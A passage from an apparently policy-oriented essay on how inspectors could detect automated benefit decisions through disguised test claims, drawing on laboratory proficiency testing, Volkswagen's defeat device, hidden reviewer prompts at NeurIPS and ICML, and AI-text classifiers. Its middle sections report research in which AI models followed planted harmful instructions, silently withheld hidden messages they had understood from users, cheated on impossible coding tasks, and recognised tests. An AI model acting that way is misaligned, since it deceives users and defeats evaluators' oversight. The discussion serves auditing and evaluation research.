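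States would have to decide how many missed breaches and false accusations they can tolerate. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material, has numerical goals for the probabilities of detection and false alarm. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reports that the agency accepted its advisers' figures in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

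### Which claims to send

An agency may automate some types of claim and leave the rest to officials. Suppose it handles ten types in equal numbers, and software decides only the renewals. Since a is 10%, the inspectorate needs 36 randomly chosen claims for a 95% chance of a hit. If the inspectorate instead sent two claims of each type, 20 in total, the two renewals would give it a 96% chance.

If the inspectorate already knew that renewals were the problem, it could send only the two renewals. But if it guessed wrong and sent only first-time claims, it would never get a hit. So it makes sense to cover every type first and then concentrate on the most likely ones, perhaps simple claims that arrive in large numbers. Because the invented agreement lets software grant claims, the inspectorate also has to write claims that the software would refuse.

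Veterinary inspectors call this risk-based sampling. It finds more cases for the same effort, but finding none is evidence mainly about the types tested. To draw a conclusion about the whole agency, the inspectorate would have to estimate how much more common automation is in those types than in the others.

### What AI agents change about the cost

AI agents can now run such tests with little human labor. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used agents to study how the social network X chooses posts for its users. They wrote 14 personas, with traits such as age, home town and political views, and planned 80 accounts for each. GPT-4o read the posts each account received and decided whether to like them, read the replies, follow the author or move on. The accounts ran in November 2024, around the US presidential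 election, and received more than 200,000 posts.

Within each persona, the researchers randomly changed the age, gender or location that X could see or infer, and kept the agent's behavior the same. Averaged across all personas, two of the 18 effects were statistically significant at the 5% level, but neither was after correction for multiple tests. Within individual personas, 26 of 252 effects were significant. Chance alone would produce about 13, so some of the 26 are probably real, but it isn't clear which. Effects in opposite directions seem to have canceled out in the averages, as gender gaps did across Kline and colleagues' companies. An inspectorate that tests every type of claim separately would avoid this but get more false positives.

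A large dataset can also contain few independent observations. The agents saw over 200,000 posts, but accounts with the same persona behave alike, so Morosini and colleagues treated the 14 personas as the independent units when calculating the uncertainty in their comparison of X's two feeds. If one model writes 300 disability claims from 14 templates, the inspectorate should be similarly cautious about counting them as 300 independent tests.

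Of the 1,120 planned accounts, only 826 got past X's verification checks. A benefits agency is likely to check much more than a social network, and AI doesn't supply a valid identity number, a bank account or a doctor who will confirm a diagnosis. Suppose these cost $100 per claimant, and AI cuts the cost of writing a claim from $50 to $1. The cost of 373 probes would then fall by only a third, from about $56,000 to $38,000.

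The agency's own workload would not fall. If an official needs 40 minutes per claim, 36 probes take 24 hours of work and 373 take about 250 hours. The 20,000 probes needed to detect a 1% automation rate with an error-prone probe would occupy twelve officials for about seven months.

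## What happens when the organization recognises the test?

An agency that recognizes a probe can give it to an official and leave every other claim to software. The inspectorate would then learn how the agency handles probes, which may differ from how it handles claimants. Passive observation is less vulnerable to this because it covers the agency's ordinary claims, and the agency would have to change how it treats those to look compliant.

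An organization needs far fewer staff if it treats only the tests properly. Suppose software decides all of an agency's 30,000 monthly refusals, and the inspectorate adds 300 probes a month. If an official needs 40 minutes per claim, two officials can handle the probes, while handling the 30,000 refusals would take 125.

Let r be the share of probes that the agency recognizes, and suppose that a recognized probe never leaves its mark. The chance that one probe produces a hit falls to:

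a × s × (1 − r)

If software decides 10% of claims and s is 0.8, the inspectorate needs 36 probes for a 95% chance of at least one hit when the agency recognizes none of them. It needs 74 if the agency recognizes half, and 373 if it recognizes nine in ten. If r is 0.9, 300 probes without a hit would rule out only automation above 12.5%, compared with 1.25% if r is 0. The inspectorate therefore has to estimate r as well as s, and there is much less evidence about r.

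### The same sample, sent openly and in disguise

The best measurements of how knowing about a test changes the result come from medical laboratories, because a tester can send them the same sample twice. In a blind test, the laboratory knows it is being tested but doesn't know the right answer. In a double-blind test, it doesn't know it is being tested either. Laboratory scientists usually call the first kind "open" and the second "blind", so their "blind proficiency tests" are double-blind tests.

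In *Comparison of laboratory performance with blind and mail-distributed proficiency testing samples* (1977), LaMotte, Guerrant and colleagues added drugs to urine and sent it to hospital administrators and methadone centers. These collaborators forwarded the samples to their usual laboratories as if they came from patients. The same laboratories also received identical samples by mail, labeled as part of a testing program run by the US Center for Disease Control.

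The results appear in a review for the US Department of Justice by Peterson and Gaensslen (2001), *Developing Criteria for Model External DNA Proficiency Testing*. Wherever LaMotte and colleagues could compare the two, the laboratories found a larger share of the drugs in the open samples. Later studies in the review give a sense of how large the gap can be, and how much it varies:

| What the laboratories looked for | Correct on open samples | Correct on double-blind samples |
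|---|---|---|
| Drugs in urine, 1973–1980 | 100% | 36–60% |
| Drugs in urine, 1987 (open) and 1989 (double-blind) | 99.2% | 97% |
| HIV, US Army program, 1988 | 100% | 99.6% |

Peterson and Gaensslen suggest that the gap shrank because technology and standards improved, but add that some later studies may have been too small to detect a difference. In a 1996 study of nearly 7,000 pairs of HIV samples, laboratories got 16 of the double-blind samples and 11 of the open ones wrong, a difference that could be due to chance.

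Part of the gap between open and disguised samples came from special treatment. In a 1988 survey, some laboratories admitted to analyzing test samples several times, giving them to a chosen analyst, or waiting until the equipment was working at its best. But disguised samples could also do worse without any special treatment of the open ones, because a laboratory may choose a cheaper and less sensitive method when a doctor's request doesn't specify one.

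The clearest comparison is *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing* (Parsons, Reilly and colleagues, 2001), which sent up to 42 certified laboratories samples disguised as patients' specimens, along with samples from the same batches that the laboratories knew were tests. A result was unacceptable if it missed the target by more than 4 micrograms per deciliter or 10%, whichever was greater. The share of unacceptable results was 17.7% for the disguised samples and 4.5% for the open ones.

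In the first phase, 13 of 22 laboratories did significantly worse on the disguised samples than on the open ones. Seven passed the open test but scored below the 80% pass mark on the disguised samples. Parsons and colleagues concluded that about 60% of laboratories made special efforts on open samples, but that most of the differences were too small to matter to patients.

These figures can't be used as estimates of r because they show how laboratories behave when told about a test, while an inspectorate needs to know how often an agency would recognise a disguised one. They also concern extra care by people who would have done the work anyway. Switching from software to an official is a bigger change, so it could affect an agency's results more.

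### How a disguise fails

Peterson and Gaensslen also tried out double-blind tests of DNA laboratories. They invented crimes, had a contractor prepare the biological evidence, and submitted most of the cases through the police or through other laboratories. The target laboratories had agreed that they might receive a test, but their staff didn't know whether or when one would come.

One laboratory recognized one of the first ten cases. A criminalist noticed small inconsistencies in the collection times on the packaging and saw that the slides had not been prepared in the usual way for that area. The project team had not asked the local hospital how it prepared its slides. But the supervisor sent the case on without comment, so the DNA analysts still didn't know it was a test. Likewise, if mailroom staff at a benefits agency recognized a test, it would do no harm unless it affected who or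 what decided the claim.

The one in ten estimate is very uncertain and is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. If an agency recognized 45% of an inspectorate's probes, the inspectorate would need nearly twice as many, which is inconvenient but manageable. But an agency that wants to hide automation has far more reason to look for probes than those laboratories had.

Another case failed because its invented story didn't cover a follow-up request. The laboratory had blood from the suspect and asked the police for a sample from the victim. The police tried to talk the laboratory out of the request and didn't tell the project team, which learned of it only many months later. An official who reads a puzzling disability claim may also write back with a question, so the inspectorate needs someone ready to answer as the claimant.

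Forensic laboratories have since taken up double-blind testing on a larger scale. *Blind testing in firearms* explains that analysts may behave differently in ordinary open tests, which differ from real cases in their packaging and paperwork. It notes that the US National Academy of Sciences recommended blind proficiency testing in 2009. The Houston Forensic Science Center later introduced it in six sections, including toxicology, firearms and fingerprints, as Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) describe in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*. They first studied how each section receives its evidence so that the invented cases would look like real ones. This is easier for a laboratory that tests itself, because an outside inspectorate would have to learn an agency's habits without its help.

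### Volkswagen

The best-known case of a recognized test involved Volkswagen's diesel cars. Regulators used to measure the exhaust of new cars in a laboratory, with the wheels on rollers and a fixed, published driving pattern. Volkswagen's software recognized these conditions and turned the pollution controls fully on. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that US rules allowed.

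Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the problem by fitting portable instruments to diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They published their results in 2014, and the US Environmental Protection Agency formally accused Volkswagen in September 2015. These drives were also tests, but the software treated them as ordinary driving.

The gap between laboratory and road results exposed Volkswagen's cheating. An inspectorate could look for such a gap by announcing some claims as tests and disguising similar ones as ordinary claims. If the agency caught the wrongly ticked box on nearly all the announced claims but missed it on most of the disguised ones, it would clearly be treating tests differently. It might have switched from software to officials, or its officials might have been more careful, like the laboratory staff. If the agency also recognized the disguised claims,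 the gap would disappear and the comparison would fail.

### The hidden prompts at NeurIPS 2026

NeurIPS, a large AI conference, bans reviewers from uploading the papers they review to chatbots, though they may use chatbots for background research. To catch violations in 2026, its organizers used hidden instructions like ICML's to get chatbots to include phrases such as "This work addresses the central challenge" in reviews. A human reviewer might well write such a phrase, so a match would be weak evidence unless the phrase had been drawn at random.

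Many reviewers noticed the hidden text. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover who had eight papers to review, told The Transmitter that he rejected the first one because he thought its authors had planted the text, as some authors have done to get better reviews. He withdrew his objection after finding hidden text in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss it on Reddit. He thinks other reviewers may have rejected papers for the same reason. The organizers say they replied to reviewers who noticed the text and told them not to penalize the papers.

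Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed and in the organizers' copy of her own paper. She called the method a "poor mechanism" that does not address the larger problems of peer review. Auer objected that a trap based on a presumption of bad faith damages the relationship that reviewing depends on.

Nihar Shah, who led a similar test at ICML and shared its method with NeurIPS, called hidden prompts "viable and feasible". He said researchers had shown overwhelming support because they were tired of reviewers who pasted in AI-written text. His evidence for the method is the hundreds of violations ICML found. His impression of its popularity and the complaints on social media are weak evidence of what most reviewers think.

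The NeurIPS organizers declined to discuss their prompts in detail, saying this would make the prompts less effective. But once reviewers discuss the prompts in public, one person's discovery can warn everyone else. The same could happen among benefits agencies, especially if they share a software supplier or belong to the same association. If one agency recognised the inspectorate's probes, the probes might then stop working at all of them.

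Auer's first reaction also points to a possible false positive. An official who finds a hidden sentence about the claimant's full recovery may refuse the claim as attempted fraud, and the inspectorate may mistake this for a decision by software that acted on the sentence. The inspectorate would have to read the reasons in the letter before counting the refusal as evidence of an automated decision.

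### Does software notice probes?

Officials may never see hidden text, but their software might notice it and tell them. *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (Guey, Jahangir and colleagues, 2026) studied whether AI assistants do this. The researchers gave four models simple research tasks, such as looking up an inventory count or the status of a reservation on a simulated public notice board. In most sessions, the page with the answer also contained a message addressed to a different AI.

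Some messages were harmless, and others asked for something harmful, such as reporting a false count. Half were in plain English and half in ROT13, a code that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. In half of the sessions, the user also asked the model to mention any messages meant for other AI agents. The main experiment had 1,280 sessions, including some with no message as a control.

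| Message | Sessions where the model reported it, without the user's request | With the user's request |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, harmless | 2 of 128 | 116 of 128 |
| Plain text, harmful | 16 of 128 | 127 of 128 |
| In code, harmless | 2 of 128 | 70 of 128 |
| In code, harmful | 0 of 128 | 70 of 128 |

The table counts only reports that identified the message as meant for another AI. Under a looser definition, models reported 36 of the 128 harmful plain-text messages without a request, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 29 of those reports.

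The models differed widely on coded messages, which the averages don't show. After the request, GPT-5.6 Sol reported all 64 and Gemini 3 Flash reported 56, but Qwen3.5 reported only 13. Claude reported seven, but its provider's filter blocked most of these sessions, so that figure is weak evidence of what Claude would have done without the filter.

A model that doesn't mention a message may still have understood it. Guey and colleagues confirmed 11 plain-text sessions in which a model's private notes showed that it had understood the message but didn't tell the user about it. In one, Gemini wrote in its private notes that the message asked another AI to publish the user's private filename and that it would not comply. It then reported the status the user had asked about without mentioning the message. An agency's software could similarly detect a probe without any official finding out.

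The models did what the harmful messages asked in 6 of 512 sessions, and in all 6 the user had not asked them to report messages. This doesn't show how often they would add a harmless planted phrase to a letter. The models also sometimes reported messages that weren't there. The researchers' detection rule counted such a report in 7 of the 128 control sessions where the user had asked about messages, though some of these could be false detections.

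I wouldn't apply these rates directly to an inspectorate's probes. The messages were visible on the page and addressed to a different AI, unlike a planted instruction. The user also asked for a reference code that appeared only inside the message, which gave the models a reason to read it closely. Guey and colleagues used one code, four kinds of task and a simulated notice board, with no real organization involved.

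Some models can also tell a test from real use and may behave differently as a result. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a growing concern. Models as well as people may therefore recognize an inspectorate's probes.

### Making probes harder to recognize

Disguising probes is useful even if the organization can still recognise most of them. If the agency with 30,000 refusals and 300 probes a month could catch 90% of the probes only by also setting aside 20% of its real claims, officials would have to decide about 6,300 claims a month, which would take 26 officials instead of two. The more closely the probes resemble ordinary claims, the more real claimants get an official's attention, which is the purpose of the agreement.

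However, claims that officials and software would decide differently tend to be unusual, which makes them harder to disguise. The claim with the wrongly ticked box is a good compromise because real claimants make that mistake too. A claim from a woman who spent the whole month in hospital is rarer, so the inspectorate should send such claims only about as often as real ones arrive.

Realistic material can also change what a test measures. Slater and colleagues used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to test another. Earlier research had found that giving the inventing model real software code made the scenarios more realistic. In two of the four pairings of models, the code also reduced the average score for cheating on impossible coding tasks, from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8 on a ten-point scale. The other two pairings already scored near the minimum. Slater and colleagues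 did not establish whether the lower scores were more accurate or the code had merely limited the scenarios. An inspectorate that makes its probes more realistic should therefore measure their sensitivity again.

The senders have to vary as well. If 300 claims share an address, a bank or a writing style, one suspicious official can expose them all. The inspectorate would do better to spread the claims over time, vary their authors and stop using a design once an agency has discovered it.

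To estimate r, the inspectorate could mix 50 old probes with 50 real claims, remove the names, and ask experienced officials from outside the agency to pick out the probes. The agency's own officials would have a reason to hide any ability to recognize probes. Someone who guesses will sort about 50 of the 100 correctly, give or take 5, so a score of 70 would show that the disguise is weak. The result may still understate r, since the agency can also see when and how each claim arrived.

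Peterson and Gaensslen estimated that a double-blind DNA test would cost 7 to 50 times as much as an open one. Testing each of 150 laboratories once a year would have cost between $220,000 and $1.51 million, or roughly $1,500 to $10,000 per test. Their advisory panel judged a national program impractical at the time, though the World Anti-Doping Agency sends double-blind samples to the laboratories it accredits.

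The panel preferred outside audits of finished cases, in which an auditor picks a real case and has the evidence tested again if necessary. The analysts can't have given the case special treatment as a test, because the auditor picked it after they had finished. An inspectorate could do the same with old disability claims, but only if the agency gave it access to the files.

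## Do active tests reveal more than passive observation?

An auditor who reopens finished claims is observing passively, because the agency would have made those decisions anyway. An inspectorate without access to the files can still observe from outside by reading refusal letters that claimants share, comparing the number of refusals with the number of officials, and noting when replies arrive. Whether probes would reveal more depends on what the inspectorate wants to know. The best evidence comes from peer review, where researchers have used both methods to look for AI, in one case at the same conference and under the same ban.

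### What each method can rule out

Suppose an agency's northern office refuses 40% of disability claims and its southern office refuses 25%. The northern office may use software to decide claims, or its claimants may be healthier. An observer can adjust for age and diagnosis, but the medical letters will still differ in ways the statistics don't capture.

Suppose the inspectorate sends the same borderline claim to each office under 200 invented names, and the northern office refuses 80 while the other refuses 50. Differences between claimants can't explain the gap, and luck probably doesn't either, since the gap is more than three times its standard error. The northern office might still have a strict manager instead of a program, so the inspectorate would follow up with claims that officials and software would probably decide differently. Because it wrote the claims, it would also know which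 refusals were wrong.

Passive observation covers every real decision, including kinds of claim that no inspector would think to invent. If software decides 1% of an agency's 30,000 monthly refusals, it affects 300 people a month, but 300 probes would reach the software only about three times. Passive observation also deceives nobody, takes up no official's time and involves no test that the agency could recognize. But it works only if automated decisions show signs that outsiders can see and interpret.

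### Classifiers at ICLR, hidden phrases at ICML

Passive observation can mean running a text classifier on finished reviews to judge from their wording whether AI wrote them. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) ran the commercial classifier GPTZero on all 28,028 reviews for ICLR 2024, a conference that publishes its reviews. They counted a review as AI-assisted if GPTZero estimated a chance below 50% that a person had written it. By that standard, 4,887 reviews, or about 17.4%, were AI-assisted.

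They then ran GPTZero on reviews from 2018 to 2023, all written before ChatGPT was available, and it wrongly flagged 1.7% on average. Subtracting this left an estimate of 15.8%. The old reviews made it possible to measure the detector's error, as a known right answer does in an active test. An inspectorate could do the same with letters an agency sent before it bought any software.

Russo Latona and colleagues call their 15.8% estimate a lower bound because they didn't adjust for AI-assisted reviews that GPTZero missed. It is a lower bound only if GPTZero still wrongly flagged no more than about 1.7% of human reviews in 2024. The estimate also depends on the cutoff, and it fell to just over 7% when they counted only reviews with less than a 5% chance of being human-written.

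The hidden phrases at ICML 2026 exposed 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. This figure is far from Russo Latona and colleagues' estimate for ICLR, partly because the two measure different things. ICML acted only against reviewers who had agreed not to use a language model, while ICLR had no such ban and in 2026, for example, let reviewers use one if they disclosed it. ICML's phrases also appear in a review only if the reviewer gives the PDF to a model and copies some of its output, whereas a classifier may also flag a review that a model only polished. ICML counted individual reviews that it could act on, while Russo Latona and colleagues estimated a share of all reviews without having to prove any single case.

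### Both methods under the same ban

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) allow a fairer comparison in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. They ran the classifier Pangram on a sample of ICML 2026 reviews and surveyed reviewers anonymously after the conference. They report that reviewers wrote roughly 53,000 reviews under Policy A, which banned LLM use, and 34,000 under Policy B, which allowed limited LLM help.

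| Measure | Policy A (no language models) | Policy B (limited help) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing the planted phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Surveyed reviewers who said they had used a language model | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram did not classify as human-written | 47.8% | 63.0% |

None of these figures is the true rate. The survey left out reviewers whom ICML had already caught, and its respondents were more likely than average to have won an award for good reviewing. Pangram's figure includes reviews it classified as partly AI-written, and it groups reviews by the paper's policy, so some reviews in the Policy B column came from Policy A reviewers.

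Even so, the hidden phrases missed most violations. They caught about one in fifteen if 22.5% of the Policy A reviews involved a language model, and about one in thirty if 47.8% did. In the organizers' trials, most models had followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. One reason for the difference is that a reviewer can ask a chatbot to polish a draft without giving it the PDF.

With a sensitivity between one in fifteen and one in thirty, 300 probes without a hit would rule out only automation rates above roughly 15% to 30%, compared with 1.25% at a sensitivity of 0.8. An inspectorate that measured sensitivity only on its own software could therefore set this limit too low by a factor of more than ten.

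Neither method measured how often reviewers broke Policy B, the closer parallel to the invented agreement, because neither could separate permitted help from forbidden help. The survey came closest. It was anonymous, so reviewers could safely admit breaking the rules, and 36.5% of the Policy B reviewers admitted at least one forbidden use, such as asking a model to identify a paper's weaknesses. An inspectorate might learn a good deal from an anonymous survey of an agency's officials, if it could reach them.

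Kim and colleagues also combined random assignment with the classifier. Among reviewers who had said either policy would suit them, the organizers randomly assigned 1,008 to Policy A and 912 to Policy B. On papers reviewed by both groups, Pangram classified 48.2% of the Policy A reviews and 35.4% of the Policy B reviews as human-written. If Pangram makes the same mistakes in both groups, those mistakes can shrink the gap but not create it, so Policy A's ban probably did reduce the use of AI. States could borrow this design by introducing a delegation limit in randomly chosen offices first and monitoring all offices.

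### Four classifiers, four answers

Other researchers have run several classifiers on the reviews for ICLR 2026. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, used his own company's EditLens, which also estimates how heavily AI edited a text. It classified 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. *Sem-Detect* (2026) describes a competing classifier and compares it with EditLens on about 600 of the papers. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, used two more, MELD and GigaCheck.

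| Classifier | Share of ICLR 2026 reviews flagged | What a flag means |
|---|---|---|
| *Sem-Detect* | 5% | Fully AI-generated |
| GigaCheck | 16.5% | Scores higher than 99.9% of reviews from before 2023 |
| EditLens | 21% (24% in the sample of 600 papers) | Fully AI-generated |
| MELD | 44.6% | Scores higher than 99.9% of reviews from before 2023 |

Much of the disagreement concerns reviews that people wrote and AI edited. In the sample of 600 papers, EditLens classified 32% of reviews as refined by AI, and *Sem-Detect* classified 61% that way. MELD flags nearly every review that a model wrote from scratch, but Gusev found that it also flagged 39.5% of human reviews that a model had only polished. GigaCheck flagged 7.7% of those polished reviews.

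These rates allow a rough comparison of the classifiers. If EditLens is right about the mix of reviews, MELD should flag about 37% of them (all of the generated reviews and 39.5% of the refined ones). If *Sem-Detect* is right, it should flag about 29%. It flagged 44.6%, higher than either prediction but closer to EditLens's. Perhaps AI changed the reviewers' drafts more than it changed those in Gusev's test.

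The classifiers also show different trends. Between ICLR 2026 and ICLR 2027, MELD's figure rose from 44.6% to 62.7%, while GigaCheck's rose only from 16.5% to 16.8%. It is more likely that AI editing has grown and GigaCheck mostly doesn't flag it than that GigaCheck fails to recognize newer models. Gusev found that GigaCheck flagged 99 of 100 reviews that one recent model wrote from scratch, and 99 of 100 from another. An observer can't confirm that explanation without knowing how reviewers produced at least some of the reviews.

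### When the rule allows some help

Classifiers have become good at the easier task of separating fully AI-written reviews from fully human ones. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested five classifiers on about 50,000 reviews of known origin. One of them, Pangram, identified 98.3% of the fully AI-written reviews and flagged none of the fully human ones, though some of the human ones may have been in its training data. After an AI tool paraphrased AI-written reviews to hide their origin, Pangram still classified 92.8% of them as AI or mixed.

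Detectors sometimes mistake reviews that a person wrote and a model polished for AI-written ones. Pangram made this error on 3.1% of polished reviews, and GPTZero on 3.4%. Suppose a conference permits polishing and receives 10,000 reviews, including 5,000 that models polished and 100 that they wrote outright. Pangram would flag about 98 of the 100 violations and 155 of the permitted reviews, so most of the accusations would be false. As with an inspectorate's probes, the share of false accusations depends on how common violations are, which is often what the observer wants to find out. Because classifiers make such errors, Saha and colleagues think Emi's 21% may overstate the number of violations at ICLR.

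Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, argue that even a more accurate classifier would not show whether a reviewer broke the rules. A reviewer who writes a full assessment and has a model correct the English follows most conferences' rules, while one who pastes a confidential paper into a public chatbot breaks them, even if she then writes every word herself. A classifier will rate the first reviewer's text as more suspicious. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia want organizers to test the evidence against the rule, using disclosures, edit histories and records from approved tools as well as the text.

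Like a planted phrase, a classifier applied to refusal letters might show that software wrote a letter, but not that software decided the claim.

### The NeurIPS position papers

Conferences have also punished people based on a classifier's output. The NeurIPS 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, required authors to write the papers substantially themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. According to NeurIPS (2026), the track's chairs ran the classifier Pangram on the submissions, and 273 of 969 (28.2%) got the top score of 100%.

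That score doesn't mean that AI wrote every word. Pangram divides a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words, flags each window that it considers more than 75% likely to contain AI-generated text, and reports the share of windows flagged. A few AI-written sentences might be enough to flag a whole window. So the chairs tried again with windows of about 100 words:

| Pangram score | Share of papers, default windows | Share of papers, 100-word windows |
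|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 70.5% | 62.3% |
| At least 90% | 42.7% | 12.7% |
| 100% | 28.2% | 2.2% |

The chairs' control test suggests that the drop from 28.2% to 2.2% doesn't mean most of the original flags were mistakes. They had ChatGPT write ten position papers. With the default windows, all ten scored 100%. With 100-word windows, none did, and only seven reached 90%. Smaller windows give Pangram less text to analyze at a time, so it misses more AI writing. Even a paper written entirely by ChatGPT may therefore score below 100% with small windows.

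Other checks supported the finding that authors had used a lot of AI. Among 159 papers from another conference in 2022, before ChatGPT, none scored 50% or more. The chairs also took passages from ten of those papers and had a model edit or rewrite them. Pangram flagged none of the edits that the rules allowed, and it flagged the clearly forbidden ones. But ten samples can't rule out an error rate like the 3.1% that Saha and colleagues found, because at that rate ten polished passages would all go unflagged 73% of the time.

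The chairs rejected 178 papers, or 18.4%, without a normal right of appeal. Of these, 77 scored at least 90% with the smaller windows. Another 79 scored at least 80% and had an author with other suspicious submissions, and 22 scored at least 50% although their authors had denied using AI or not declared it. For another 123 papers, the chairs asked authors to prove that they had followed the rule. These authors had to supply a version history showing that they had developed the content before using AI and had checked it afterward.

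Saha and colleagues think these rejections may be sound because a paper contains many windows. If Pangram wrongly flags 3% of polished windows independently of one another, it will almost never flag 80% of the windows in one paper. But the errors may not be independent, since an author whose style resembles AI writing could be flagged in many windows. In the worst case, 3% of honestly polished papers would look entirely AI-written, which could be up to 29 of the 969. NeurIPS concedes that authors who use AI extensively but responsibly are often indistinguishable from those who break the rule. It decided that the burden of this uncertainty should fall on those authors rather than the reviewers.

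Reversing the burden of proof in this way may be tolerable for a conference, because authors can submit elsewhere, but a treaty inspectorate would need the states' consent to do it. Asking for records after a suspicious result is still sensible, because a version history, unlike the finished text, can show who did what.

### Do the decisions repeat each other?

Gusev also measured something closer to judgment than style: whether the reviewers of a paper find the same faults. He had a language model list the problems that each review raised and match those that were the same:

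overlap = problems that both reviews raise / problems in the shorter list

If one reviewer raises five problems, another raises eight, and they share two, the overlap is 2/5, or 40%. At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. In those two years, pairs of reviews that MELD flagged overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than unflagged pairs on the same paper.

Gusev tested two other explanations for that gap. Reviews written in the same AI style might be easier to match, so he had a model rewrite human reviews without changing their content, which raised the overlap by less than one point. Reviewers who write like AI might also tend to make common criticisms. But among reviews from before ChatGPT, those that MELD rated most AI-like did not overlap noticeably more than the others. This suggests that some reviewers had taken their criticisms, and not just their wording,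 from language models.

The evidence has gaps. Overlap also rose between unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%, perhaps because some reviewers used AI without leaving traces. A language model did the matching, and no human checked it. Gusev warns against using the classifier's labels to act against individual reviewers.

This kind of observation is possible because several people review each paper. A benefits agency usually decides each claim once, so an observer seldom sees two officials judge the same case. The inspectorate would have to send the same claim many times to get repeated decisions, so active testing has a real advantage here.

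### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 shows that passive observation can fail even when the law requires organizations to publish information. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tools for race and gender bias every year. They must also publish the results and notify applicants. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

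In the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check what 391 employers had published. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because the lack of a notice doesn't show whether an employer has broken the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do.

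A later official audit suggests that the city's own checks were weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in two years. The auditors also ran an active test by calling the city's helpline with questions about hiring tools. They knew where each call should have gone, so they could tell directly that operators sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place.

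Probes could reduce the uncertainty about the silent employers. In an experiment like Daniel Rock's, half of the résumés contain the hidden text of a job advertisement. If the two halves got through at different rates, that would show that an employer's software affects who gets through, but not whether it influences the decision enough to fall under the law.

### Choosing the next question

A tester can also use each answer to choose the next question. Suppose a program scores claims from 1 to 1,000 and refuses every claim below a secret cutoff. A tester who knows how the scoring works can send a claim that scores 500. If the program refuses it, the cutoff is higher, so she tries 750, and so on. She can find the cutoff with ten claims, while an observer reading randomly chosen decisions would need hundreds to locate it nearly as precisely.

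*Active Fairness Auditing*, a 2022 paper by Tom Yan and Chicheng Zhang, applied this idea to fairness audits. Their auditor chooses its queries to estimate how differently a model treats two groups with as few queries as possible. Hartmann and colleagues returned to the problem in 2026. In both cases, the auditor could query the model directly and knew that a model was answering.

An inspectorate could look for an agency's cutoff by sending ten written claims in a row, choosing each one based on the last answer. If each reply takes fifteen working days, this would take about seven months. The inspectorate could instead send 31 evenly spaced claims at once, find the two between which the answer changes, and send 31 more that fall between them. That would take 62 claims but only six weeks. A more serious problem is that officials don't all use the same cutoff. One lenient official could send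 the whole search in the wrong direction, so the inspectorate would have to repeat each claim several times.

### Using signs to place probes

Active tests are better for finding out whether a particular detail changes a decision, or whether software handled a particular request. They are poor at measuring how widespread a practice is unless the tester knows how many cases the probes miss. Passive observation is better for finding trends and suspicious organizations, and for measuring the effect on real people. For example, Russo Latona and colleagues estimated that an AI-assisted review raised a borderline paper's chance of acceptance by 4.9 percentage points. A test with fictitious papers could not have shown what happened to real authors.

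An inspectorate can use passive signs to decide where to send probes. In the earlier example of 1,000 agencies, 50 of which automate every refusal, one probe to each gave 135 hits, of which only 30% came from automated agencies. Suppose the inspectorate first looks for agencies that issue implausibly many refusals per official, and this check picks out 60% of the automated agencies and 10% of the others. It would then send 125 probes instead of 1,000 and get about 34 hits, of which 72% would come from automated agencies.

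The calculation assumes that the sign and the probe go wrong for different reasons. Understaffing could affect both, because an understaffed office issues many refusals per official and its officials overlook more letters. If those officials triggered the probe 30% of the time instead of 10%, only 46% of the hits would come from automated agencies. A second kind of probe would help, especially one that a hurried official is unlikely to trigger, such as a planted phrase.

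The inspectorate would also miss the 20 automated agencies that showed no sign of automation. It should therefore send some probes to agencies chosen at random. Otherwise, an agency could avoid testing by adding a few idle officials to its staff list.

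## What harm do test requests do, and what does national law allow?

If an inspectorate sends probes to randomly chosen agencies, most of the probes may go to agencies that follow the agreement. Officials there would spend working hours on invented claimants without having consented. The inspectorate needs to know how much harm this does, how to limit it, and whether the law allows the probes.

### What a fictitious request costs

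The easiest harm to measure is lost time. In Kline and colleagues' study of 108 US companies, employers tried to contact about 24% of more than 83,000 fictitious applicants, or roughly 20,000. If each attempt took five minutes, that is about 1,700 hours in total, or 15 hours per company over a year and a half. A charity with two employees would notice that loss much more than a national retailer would.

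A tester can also take something that a real person needed. If a recruiter interviews only eight applicants and one of them is fictitious, a real applicant may miss out on an interview. An agency may book a medical examination for a claimant who never comes. Testers can limit this harm by withdrawing as soon as they have the reply they need.

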